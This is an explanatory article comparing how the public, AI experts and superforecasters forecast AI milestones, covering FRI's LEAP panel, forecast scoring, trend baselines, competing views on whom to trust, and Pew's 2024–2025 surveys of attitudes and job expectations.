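# Public, expert and superforecaster predictions of near-term AI milestones compared

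## Who makes these forecasts and how they are scored

Researchers who study predictions about AI usually compare three groups: the general public, AI experts, and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, asked all three when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

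The superforecasters' date and the public's are nine years apart. The weight to give this gap depends on who was in each group and how FRI will decide who was right.

### The three groups

The eight-hour question came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI has surveyed roughly monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how people get onto the panel.

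Researchers select AI experts for their professional work on AI, but the selection rule differs by study. LEAP's organisers invited people from four communities: computer scientists with highly cited or top-rated papers, economists (many of whom study AI and new technology), staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. They also invited people from TIME magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of influential figures in AI, and let invitees recommend colleagues. In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents, while people with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited pool and found that the main results barely changed, but reweighting can correct only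 for traits that the researchers recorded.

The public here means people whom a study recruits without regard to AI expertise or forecasting record. LEAP's public sample had about 1,400 members, most of whom had been highly engaged in FRI's earlier projects on an online survey platform. FRI then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school, and weighted the answers to match the US population. The sample was unusually patient for members of the public, with the median member spending 29 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the median expert and 90 for the median superforecaster. Other surveys recruit their public and expert samples differently, which complicates comparisons between surveys.

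Superforecasters originated in a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched in 2011. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions between 2011 and 2015, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* puts the total at 500 questions and more than a million forecasts. Its sample questions include whether the euro would fall below $1.20 in the next year and whether Tunisia's president would flee into exile in the next six months.

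The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won the ACE tournament. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit the win to training against cognitive biases, better algorithms for combining answers, and moving the most accurate participants into elite teams. The members of those teams were the first superforecasters. Most current superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of ACE. Good Judgment Inc. chose the rest from strong performers on Good Judgment Open, its public forecasting site. FRI invited 67 people through that company, and 60 superforecasters took part in LEAP's first three waves.

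Superforecasters' records are mostly in geopolitics, on questions that came due within about a year. It is unclear whether such a record carries over to AI, and the tournament evidence is mixed. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks subject expertise only sixth among the traits that went with accuracy, but ranks past performance in the same broad domain first. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, expect good forecasters to be more useful for revising short-range beliefs quickly than for long-range vision. A forecast made in 2026 about 2030 looks further ahead than most of the forecasts that earned superforecasters that title.

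### Milestones and attitudes

A capability milestone is a stated level of performance by an AI system, such as the eight-hour task or a given score on FrontierMath. FrontierMath is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems) with hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems, most of which take specialists hours or days. An adoption milestone is a stated level of use, such as people using generative AI in a given share of US work hours or driverless cars providing a given share of ride-hailing trips.

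AI adoption can lag behind capability by years. A new model can pass a benchmark threshold on the day it is released, whereas adoption takes longer because it depends on buyers, regulators and habits. LEAP's panellists named unreliability, cost, restrictive rules and difficulty fitting AI into existing systems among the main barriers. A forecaster may therefore be right about what AI can do but badly wrong about how fast people adopt it, and a single accuracy score across both kinds of question would hide this.

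Some survey questions measure attitudes rather than forecasts. In the same 2026 survey, FRI asked whether AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive; 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public answered that it would be somewhat or very positive. Such answers are good evidence of hopes and fears, but they cannot be compared for accuracy, because two people could agree on every fact about 2046 and still differ over whether AI had been good for the country. Murphy and colleagues make the same distinction about a survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which gathered opinions about AI's impact over two decades but attached no measurable outcome to them.

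A respondent may answer a forecasting question with a preference instead of a prediction. To discourage this, LEAP awards prizes to the people whose forecasts turn out to be most accurate.

### Probabilities, quantiles and dates

The simplest format is a probability. For example, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous math problems) by 2040.

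Respondents usually forecast quantities by giving quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. For the share of US work hours that would involve generative AI in 2030, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance of a figure below 9% (the 25th percentile), an even chance of one below 18% (the 50th) and a one-in-four chance of one above 28% (the 75th).

Date forecasts work the same way. The experts' answer of 2030 for eight-hour tasks means even odds that the milestone arrives in 2030 or earlier, so an arrival in 2028 would not by itself prove them wrong.

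Each person's 50th percentile is the middle of that person's own range, and the group's median forecast is the middle one of those individual estimates. The 18% for work hours is therefore a median of medians. Experts' central estimates for that question varied widely, with a quarter at 9% or less and another quarter at 30% or more. Across all the questions on which LEAP collected ranges, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to individual experts' uncertainty about their own answers.

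### Resolution

A forecast can be scored only once its question is resolved, meaning settled by a rule fixed in advance. LEAP respondents see the rule when they answer. FRI prefers to resolve questions from published data, but where none exist, it plans to ask the panel for its best estimate of the true value on the resolution date.

Even so, the rules sometimes fail. FRI threw out a question about AI in school classrooms because respondents had read it in opposite ways. The measurements behind a question can also become less reliable. The eight-hour question relies on METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and estimates how long a task they can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research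 are getting harder to measure.

Forecasts are easy to misread when a question resolves by a vote of the panel. If a respondent expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI progress has been rapid, that is a prediction about the vote, not a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out an error in how it framed a question of this type, and FRI revised its report.

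### The Brier score

The standard score for probabilities is the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely certain but wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

In a hypothetical example, Ruth and Omar forecast two events. The first, an AI system winning a gold medal in a contest this year, happens. The second, half of all firms reporting that they use AI by December, does not.

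| | Gold medal (happens) | Half of firms (does not happen) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90%, scores 0.01 | 80%, scores 0.64 | 0.325 |
| Omar | 60%, scores 0.16 | 30%, scores 0.09 | 0.125 |

Ruth looks far better than Omar after the gold medal, but Omar leads comfortably after the second event. Ruth would have scored better by answering 50% both times.

Two events do not establish that Omar is the better forecaster either, because the better forecaster can score worse on most individual events. Suppose the true chance of the gold medal was 60%, exactly as Omar forecast. Ruth would still beat him whenever the medal came, which would be six times in ten. In the other four cases, she would score 0.81 and he would score 0.36. Over many such events, Omar would have the better average, 0.24 to Ruth's 0.33.

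Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, put 200 questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters. The superforecasters' median forecast was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.096 against the public's 0.121, a statistically significant difference. The public's median was still more accurate on 22% of the questions. The gap doesn't measure skill alone, because the superforecasters had nine days and could read one another's reasoning from about halfway through, while each member of the public filled in a one-hour survey. The questions came from prediction markets and from data on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices, so the result shows that the superforecasters' advantage extends beyond geopolitics, but not that it extends to AI.

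AI forecasts are also harder to score because one strong new model may settle several questions at once. Ten forecasts that all depend on the pace of progress are therefore not ten independent tests.

Quantile forecasts need a different score. The one LEAP uses penalises each point of overestimation three times as heavily as a point of underestimation at the 25th percentile, and the reverse at the 75th. Both this score and the Brier score are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. But if only the top few forecasters win prizes, a forecaster may gain by exaggerating.

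Calibration is distinct from a low Brier score. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. For quantiles, about a quarter of outcomes should fall below the 25th-percentile forecasts. Perfectly calibrated forecasts can still be useless. If half the events on a list happen, someone who gives each a 50% chance is calibrated but hasn't told us which ones to expect.

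### Simple baselines

A score also means little without knowing how hard the questions were. Suppose that only 5% of the events on a list happen. Someone who knows nothing about the individual events but answers 5% every time will average just under 0.05. An expert who scores 0.09 has done worse than that, even though 0.09 is much better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time.

Two mechanical rules serve as baselines for AI milestone forecasts, one that nothing changes and the other that the recent trend continues. When FRI opened its survey in April 2026, the longest task that any AI model completed at METR's 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, so the no-change forecast for the end of the year is also 1.5 hours. The trend forecast depends on the growth rate. If the figure had been doubling every six months, for example, the trend forecast would be about four hours by the end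 of December.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock urge tournament forecasters to compare themselves with outside standards, including prediction markets. The mechanical rules are a simpler standard, but they distinguish knowing the past trend from foreseeing a change in it, which a contest between groups does not. Experts might beat the public simply because they know that AI has been improving fast, and anyone could match that by extending the trend on a chart. If experts also beat the trend line, they have foreseen something that the chart alone did not show, such as a slowdown or a jump.

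Baselines depend on data that can turn out to be wrong. For the question about work hours, FRI showed respondents a baseline of 2%, taken from an early version of a study. The later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' forecast of 18% for 2030 was nine times the original baseline, but a little over four times the revised midpoint.

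## Four views on whose AI forecasts deserve trust

Few AI forecasts have been scored so far, so anyone choosing whose to use has to rely partly on arguments about how each group makes them. Some people trust AI specialists for their knowledge, and some trust superforecasters for their track records. Others think the public's doubts are sensible, and still others would ignore all three groups and extrapolate from past trends.

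### Specialists know things that outsiders don't

The case for specialists is that they see results first. A company usually has a new capability for some time before the public can use it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, write that laboratories hold the most informative data on how far AI is automating AI research, including productivity figures and logs of code changes. Laboratories also keep some of their training techniques secret. An employee who watches an unreleased model solve a hard problem in March needs little forecasting skill to predict that the public will see the same by summer.

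The leaders of these companies have made some of the boldest forecasts. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". He described the mechanism as a loop in which AI systems that are good at coding and research help build their successors. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years.

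Some of these statements are easier to check than others. Altman's has a deadline of January 2029, although people would still argue over what counts as AGI. The statement "could come as early as 2026" is consistent with almost any outcome.

The usual reply is that these people have a stake in being believed. A chief executive who expected AGI in 2060 would struggle to raise money for this year's data centres. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms that invest the most are often the ones that make the most aggressive claims, so the spending and the forecasts reinforce each other and shouldn't count as independent evidence. Firms may also spend heavily because they fear a rival will reach AGI first, whatever date they privately expect. This is a reason not to treat the forecasts as disinterested, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

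Specialists also disagree. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. He thinks language models cannot plan and lack a working model of the world. LeCun and Amodei both had access to unreleased models, so private information alone cannot explain their forecasts.

LEAP offers a rough test of whether working in the industry changes people's forecasts. In its first three waves, FRI compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on questions about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This counts against the idea that industry staff as a whole forecast AI progress differently from the other groups. It is weaker evidence about people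 with access to unreleased models, since only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

Working with AI every day can even mislead people about how much it helps them. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers did some tasks with early-2025 AI tools and some without. According to Sarma and colleagues, the developers took 19% longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial tested how well developers judged the tools' effect on their work, not how well they forecast, and the tools have improved since. But much of what laboratory staff report about AI speeding up their own research relies on the same kind of self-assessment.

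Daniel Kokotajlo, who published the essay "What 2026 looks like" in 2021 and later led the scenario *AI 2027*, may have the best individual record among the specialists. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, two of his critics, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed the wrong way. Kokotajlo wrote the essay before he joined OpenAI, so it is better evidence for the value of studying the field closely than of having inside information. He is also only one forecaster, and people remember him because he did well.

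### Proven forecasters have better habits

Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers give more weight to forecasting skill than to subject knowledge, and their main evidence is their team's win in the ACE tournament. The case for trusting superforecasters on AI is that the habits behind that win should carry over.

Superforecasters typically begin with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. If the question is whether a government will fall within a year, they look up how often comparable governments have fallen in a year, then adjust for the news. They also tend to revise their forecasts in small steps. A forecaster who starts at 10% might move to 13% after a bad week for the government, then back to 12% after a better one. This helps protect them from overreacting to vivid stories and confident announcements, which are common in AI.

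Another advantage is practice with feedback. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of conditions in which experts judge well or badly. Experts do well on repetitive, fairly predictable tasks where they soon find out whether they were right, and badly on unique tasks without feedback. Predicting the date of human-level AI has nearly all the listed features that lead to poor judgment, while the ACE tournament, with its many similar questions and fairly quick results, had several that lead to good judgment.

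The columnist David Ignatius published a leaked claim that superforecasters had been about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. If so, forecasting skill outweighed the kind of private information that specialists claim to have. But much of the data remains classified, and outsiders can't tell whether the analysts were forecasting in their own fields. Asking an expert on the Horn of Africa to forecast the price of the rouble, for example, would be a poor test of expertise.

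Critics object that base rates mislead when a technology accelerates. Suppose that the longest task an AI system can complete doubles in length every seven months and has just reached five hours. It was about 1.5 hours a year ago and a little under half an hour a year before that. A forecaster who averages the two yearly gains will expect about seven hours next year, but if the doubling continues, the actual length will be about 16 hours. Small updates make this worse, because a forecaster who treats each new model as a modest surprise and adjusts only a little never catches up. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran in 2022, superforecasters underestimated progress on several AI tests.

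A defender of base rates would say that this forecaster chose the wrong one, because the growth rate was steady throughout and so made a better base rate than the yearly gain in hours. The arithmetic seems right to me, but the method then depends on which past cases a forecaster considers similar, and forecasters can differ widely on that. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked AI research in 1965, compared it with earlier episodes in which early success led to grand claims and then disappointment. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, compared it with measures of computing power that had grown exponentially, and came to the opposite conclusion.

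### Public doubt is a fair discount on promises

AI researchers have a long history of overpromising. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, said that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, helped write it, and he and his co-authors had more relevant experience than almost anyone alive. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the Dartmouth forecast would have seemed the most reliable available at the time, but it was badly wrong. By contrast, Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade.

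Dreyfus is a convenient example, though, and doubters have also been wrong. He also claimed that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language. That claim still looked astute when Armstrong and colleagues praised it in 2014, but it no longer does.

Armstrong and colleagues also offered statistical support for ignoring experts. Their database of AI predictions from 1950 to 2012 included 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 26 years for expert predictions and 27 for non-expert predictions. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that nothing distinguished the two groups.

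This last finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that the database had no column recording who was an expert. Somebody had misread as such a column one that marked predictions resting on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model or a philosophical argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil and the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups.

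Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AI Impacts cleaned the same database and ended up with 65 predictions instead of 95, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Still, the groups look different, with people outside the field expecting a much longer wait. The table cannot show who was right, because most of the dates were still in the future. AGI researchers might be optimistic because of what they know, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

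Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that the case against expert timelines still stands, because experts disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and research on expertise suggests that this kind of forecasting is very hard to learn. I think that's fair, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that experts' dates are doubtful, not the original claim that the public's are just as good. Sarma and colleagues repeat the original claim without the correction in their 2026 review, which language models drafted and RAND researchers checked.

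The promises people remember may not represent the field either. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers about when human-level AI would arrive. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that their predictions were not much more optimistic than those in modern surveys, and were less optimistic than the six early public statements in the database. The public may be sensible to discount prominent researchers' announcements, but could overcorrect by discounting a survey of the whole field just as much.

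Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason to expect less than the laboratories promise. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI will change society slowly because people and institutions change slowly. They do not expect the technology to stall, and write in their guide to the essay that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly".

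*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan on the World Bank's website, divides the path from invention to impact into four stages, each with its own speed limit. In the software example, researchers develop language models, companies turn them into code editors, individuals start to make simple apps with them, and eventually software adapts to each user. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. The later stages may require firms to reorganise or legislators to change the law. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though everyone involved can see the drawbacks. Electricity is the standard historical example. Productivity rose across US manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it.

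*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes both the prediction of slow diffusion and the proposed speed limits. People who expect fast diffusion point out that software spreads over the internet without new factories or power lines, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sufficiently capable AI might also help firms install it. Supporters of the slow view answer that signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a business around one. The small effects on productivity so far fit both views, since they would be expected from a technology that will never matter much and also from one like electricity in its early years.

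Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument supports only some of the public's forecasts. The public's median date of 2037 for eight-hour software tasks is a forecast about capability, and slow institutions are no reason to expect capability to arrive late. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't consider themselves sceptics, and say their expectations for AI's effect on work are high by economists' standards.

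More generally, a forecaster who doubts a claim still has to say how far to discount it. The missed promises about driverless cars are a good reason to disbelieve the next one, but they don't show whether the cars will provide 2% or 20% of ride-hailing trips in 2030. When *AI 2027* asked Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 would look like, they replied that it would be much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think people's choices could lead to very different futures. Their position is reasonable, but it leaves very little to score. They do make one sharp prediction, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events.

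### Trend lines beat judgement

The fourth view is that forecasts of where AI will be next year should come from extending existing trend lines, because financial interests and excitement about product launches don't bias this method. Armstrong and colleagues conclude from their case studies that models predict better than judgement does. They suggest asking experts to design a simple model where the experts' own judgement is poor, and using the model's predictions instead.

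Their favourite example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They attribute its success to grind, their term for progress from many people applying effort and money to a problem. Grind is predictable because one engineering team's setbacks and another's good luck average out. Insight is much harder to predict. For example, nobody can tell from a chart when the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, will be proved. Trend lines should therefore work well for AI if progress comes mainly from more computing power and steady engineering, and poorly if it depends on a new idea.

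Some of the relevant trends have been fairly regular. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. The length of task that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate, which METR calls their time horizon, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend still have to use judgement to choose which trend. In December 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at nearly five hours. Three doublings would bring that to a 40-hour working week. At seven months per doubling, this would happen around September 2027. At the faster recent pace of four months per doubling, it would happen around December 2026. It is unclear from METR's chart whether the last two years or the last six are the better guide.

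Benchmark trends also end, because scores can't exceed 100%. The best models' scores on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, rose from about 44% in 2020 to more than 86% in 2024, and another two years at that pace would have taken them past 100%. When scores near the maximum, forecasters have to switch to a harder benchmark with little history to extrapolate from. Developers can also raise scores by tuning their models to the test, which makes a rising trend weaker evidence of improving ability.

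Armstrong and colleagues propose choosing between trends by asking whether each would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. They think Moore's law passes this test. The economist Robin Hanson's model, which predicts the next economic revolution from the dates of farming and industry, does worse, because those revolutions could easily have come centuries earlier or later. The test helps expose assumptions, but it too relies on judgement. Moore's law also held partly because chipmakers planned their investments around it, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

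### What evidence would count

Part of any gap between groups may come from how the questions are worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of fully automating labour only by 2116. Those dates are 69 years apart within one profession, whereas superforecasters and the public differed by nine years on eight-hour software tasks. To show that a gap is real, researchers would need to give every group the same wording, background information and closing date, as LEAP does, and then still find the gap after rewording the question. If the new wording closes the gap, the groups were probably reading the original question differently.

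If the case for trusting specialists on capability is right, laboratory staff should do best on questions that resolve within months, while the next models are still private, and their lead should shrink on questions about later years. Superforecasters should instead show a modest advantage across many unrelated questions. If their critics are right, they will repeatedly underestimate capabilities and revise their forecasts too late. Either group also has to beat a trend line written down in advance.

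Judging who forecast adoption better requires choosing a measure of use before the results come in. The share of work hours that involve AI is better evidence than the number of accounts, because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how deeply people use a technology. Their argument would gain support if experts' forecasts were too low for test scores but too high for work hours. If the public forecast adoption accurately, it would deserve some credit, but not necessarily for understanding diffusion. If the same people's forecasts of capability were far too low, they may just have been giving low numbers for everything.

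Money is supposed to improve forecasts because careless bettors lose it. But on questions that take decades to resolve, bettors have to tie up their money for that long, and in a market with few traders, someone with a stake in an AI company might move the price on purpose. The cleanest test of whether money helps would be to pay a random half of a panel for accuracy and compare the two halves. A weaker test would compare a market's price with an unpaid panel's median on the same question on the same day. The effect of familiarity with AI is harder to test. People who expect a lot from AI are probably more likely to use it, so comparing users with non-users isn't enough. Researchers would need to give some people access or training at random, then score everyone's forecasts.

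## Pew's 2025 comparison of AI experts and the US public

In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked AI experts and ordinary Americans many of the same questions about the future of AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

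Pew asked both groups identically worded questions and recruited its public sample at random, so the survey is good evidence that experts and the public see AI differently. It is much weaker evidence about which group is right, because few of the questions have checkable answers.

### The two samples

Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from its American Trends Panel between 12 and 18 August 2024. Pew now recruits panel members by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, which gives nearly every adult some chance of selection. It weighted the answers to match the US population on traits such as age, education, race and party. Of the panel members Pew contacted, 91% took part, but the response rate is 3% if it includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out.

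No list of American AI experts exists, so Pew's researchers made one from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning research meeting, to trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. The researchers identified 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States and found email addresses for 7,933 of them.

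The first invitations, sent in mid-August, brought very few replies. Pew paused until the academic year had started, then rewrote the invitation and tested whether a $25 gift card would bring more replies. It offered the card to everyone when it launched the full survey on 3 October. By the end of the month, 1,013 experts had taken part, or 12% of the list.

Pew left the experts' answers unweighted because nobody knows the make-up of the profession. About two-thirds of the respondents worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company. Four in ten were students. Under Pew's selection rule, a doctoral student with one conference paper counts as an expert, so the results reflect the views of academic researchers more than those of staff at leading AI companies.

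Pew also commissioned 30 half-hour interviews with experts from the survey, held between 18 October and 26 November 2024. It chose roughly equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian experts, partly because the survey had too few Black and Hispanic respondents to report their views separately. The interviews help explain why some experts hold their views, but they can't be used to estimate how common those views are.

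### The gap in attitudes

| | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 56% | 17% |
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be negative | 15% | 35% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI is more likely to harm me than benefit me | 15% | 43% |

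Much of the public was undecided rather than hostile. A third expected AI's good and bad effects on the country to balance out, and another 16% weren't sure. A third of the public also didn't know whether AI would help or harm them personally, compared with 9% of experts.

Experts and the public differed most about AI's effect on how people do their jobs, which 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected to be positive. The public was most hopeful about medical care, where 44% expected a positive effect, compared with 84% of experts.

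The low response rate among experts could have inflated these differences, since people who are enthusiastic about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. But it is unlikely to explain them entirely. For the experts' 56% to fall to the public's 17% if everyone on Pew's list had answered, only about 12% of the nonrespondents could have held a positive view, a smaller share than among the public. Experts therefore seem to be more positive than the public, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

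The experts differed from the public in gender balance as well as expertise. Men made up 74% of the expert sample, and 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. Male experts were also more likely to be more excited than concerned about AI (53% vs. 30%) and to expect it to benefit them personally (81% vs. 64%). If the expert sample had equal numbers of men and women, about 50% would have expected a positive impact on the country, still nearly three times the public's figure.

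Among both experts and the public, men were nearly twice as likely as women to expect a positive impact. In the public sample, 22% of men and 12% of women did. McClain and colleagues describe the gender gap as wider among experts, which is true in percentage points but not proportionally.

Female experts were far more worried than male experts about bias, inaccurate information and the misuse of personal data, but both groups were about equally worried about job losses. Only 27% of female experts thought the people who design AI take women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of male experts. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about whom AI will serve rather than how capable it will become.

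Ethnicity probably matters too. Half of the experts were Asian, and among English-speaking Asian adults in the public sample, 31% expected a positive impact, almost double the figure for the public overall. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to compare experts with members of the public of the same age, sex, ethnicity and education. Even then, some of the experts' optimism may predate their expertise, because people who dislike AI are less likely to make a career of it.

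### Public concern since 2021

Pew has asked its public panel the question about excitement and concern every year since 2021. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) adds the answers of 5,023 adults surveyed in June 2025.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
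| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |

Almost all of the change came in the eight months after December 2022, when the share of people mainly concerned rose by 14 points. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two weeks before the December survey, so the rise coincided with the period when chatbots became widely known. The timing suggests a link, but the polls can't show what caused the rise. The 2021 question was also worded slightly differently, introducing AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do. This probably made little difference, since the 2022 results were almost the same.

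Changes since 2023 have been too small to distinguish from sampling error. Over the same two years, the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% to 47%, so greater awareness has not made the public as a whole noticeably more or less worried. The 2025 survey did not include experts, so it cannot show whether the gap between experts and the public has narrowed.

People who are concerned about AI may still be willing to use it. In a June 2025 survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high and 25% rated its benefits as high, yet 73% said they would let AI help with their day-to-day activities at least a little. A forecast of adoption based on the level of public concern could easily be too low.

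### Jobs and occupations

*Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, a chapter of Pew Research Center's 2025 report, contains the questions closest to forecasts. Among the public, 64% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. Another 5% of the public and 19% of experts expected more jobs, while 14% of the public and a third of experts thought AI would not make much difference.

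Pew also asked about ten occupations. Each respondent saw five of them, so there are about 500 expert answers per occupation, with a margin of error of four or five points. The first two columns of figures below show the share of each whole group that expected fewer jobs. The last two exclude people who answered "not sure" or gave no answer, and are calculated from Pew's rounded percentages.

| Occupation | Experts | Public | Experts with a view | Public with a view |
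|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% | 76% | 83% |
| Truck drivers | 62% | 33% | 65% | 41% |
| Journalists | 60% | 59% | 63% | 73% |
| Factory workers | 60% | 67% | 64% | 78% |
| Software engineers | 50% | 48% | 53% | 58% |
| Lawyers | 38% | 23% | 40% | 29% |
| Musicians | 35% | 45% | 37% | 56% |
| Teachers | 31% | 43% | 32% | 54% |
| Mental health therapists | 27% | 29% | 29% | 40% |
| Medical doctors | 18% | 28% | 19% | 35% |

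Between 13% and 26% of the public was unsure about each occupation, compared with at most 6% of experts. Among people who gave a definite answer, the public was more likely than experts to expect job losses in eight of the ten occupations, although the difference for software engineers is small enough to be due to chance. Among these respondents, the gap for journalists is about ten points. When unsure respondents are included, similar shares of the two groups expected losses for cashiers, journalists, software engineers and therapists.

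Truck drivers are the clearest exception. Experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for them, and the gap is still 24 points when unsure respondents are excluded. The public's most common answer, at 42%, was that AI would not make much difference to truck drivers.

Experts also rated AI's driving more highly than the public did. Asked about AI as it was in 2024, 51% of experts and 19% of the public said it would do better than people who drive passengers for a living. Jeff Gottfried, a co-author of the survey, linked the experts' answer about truckers to improvements in driverless vehicles, according to the Miami television station NBC 6. One expert told Pew's interviewers that truck drivers would "be gone in 10, 20 years probably".

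A favorable opinion of AI doesn't determine how someone answers the question about jobs. Pew's question combines a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast of how widely it will be adopted, so it is unclear which of the two experts and the public disagreed about.

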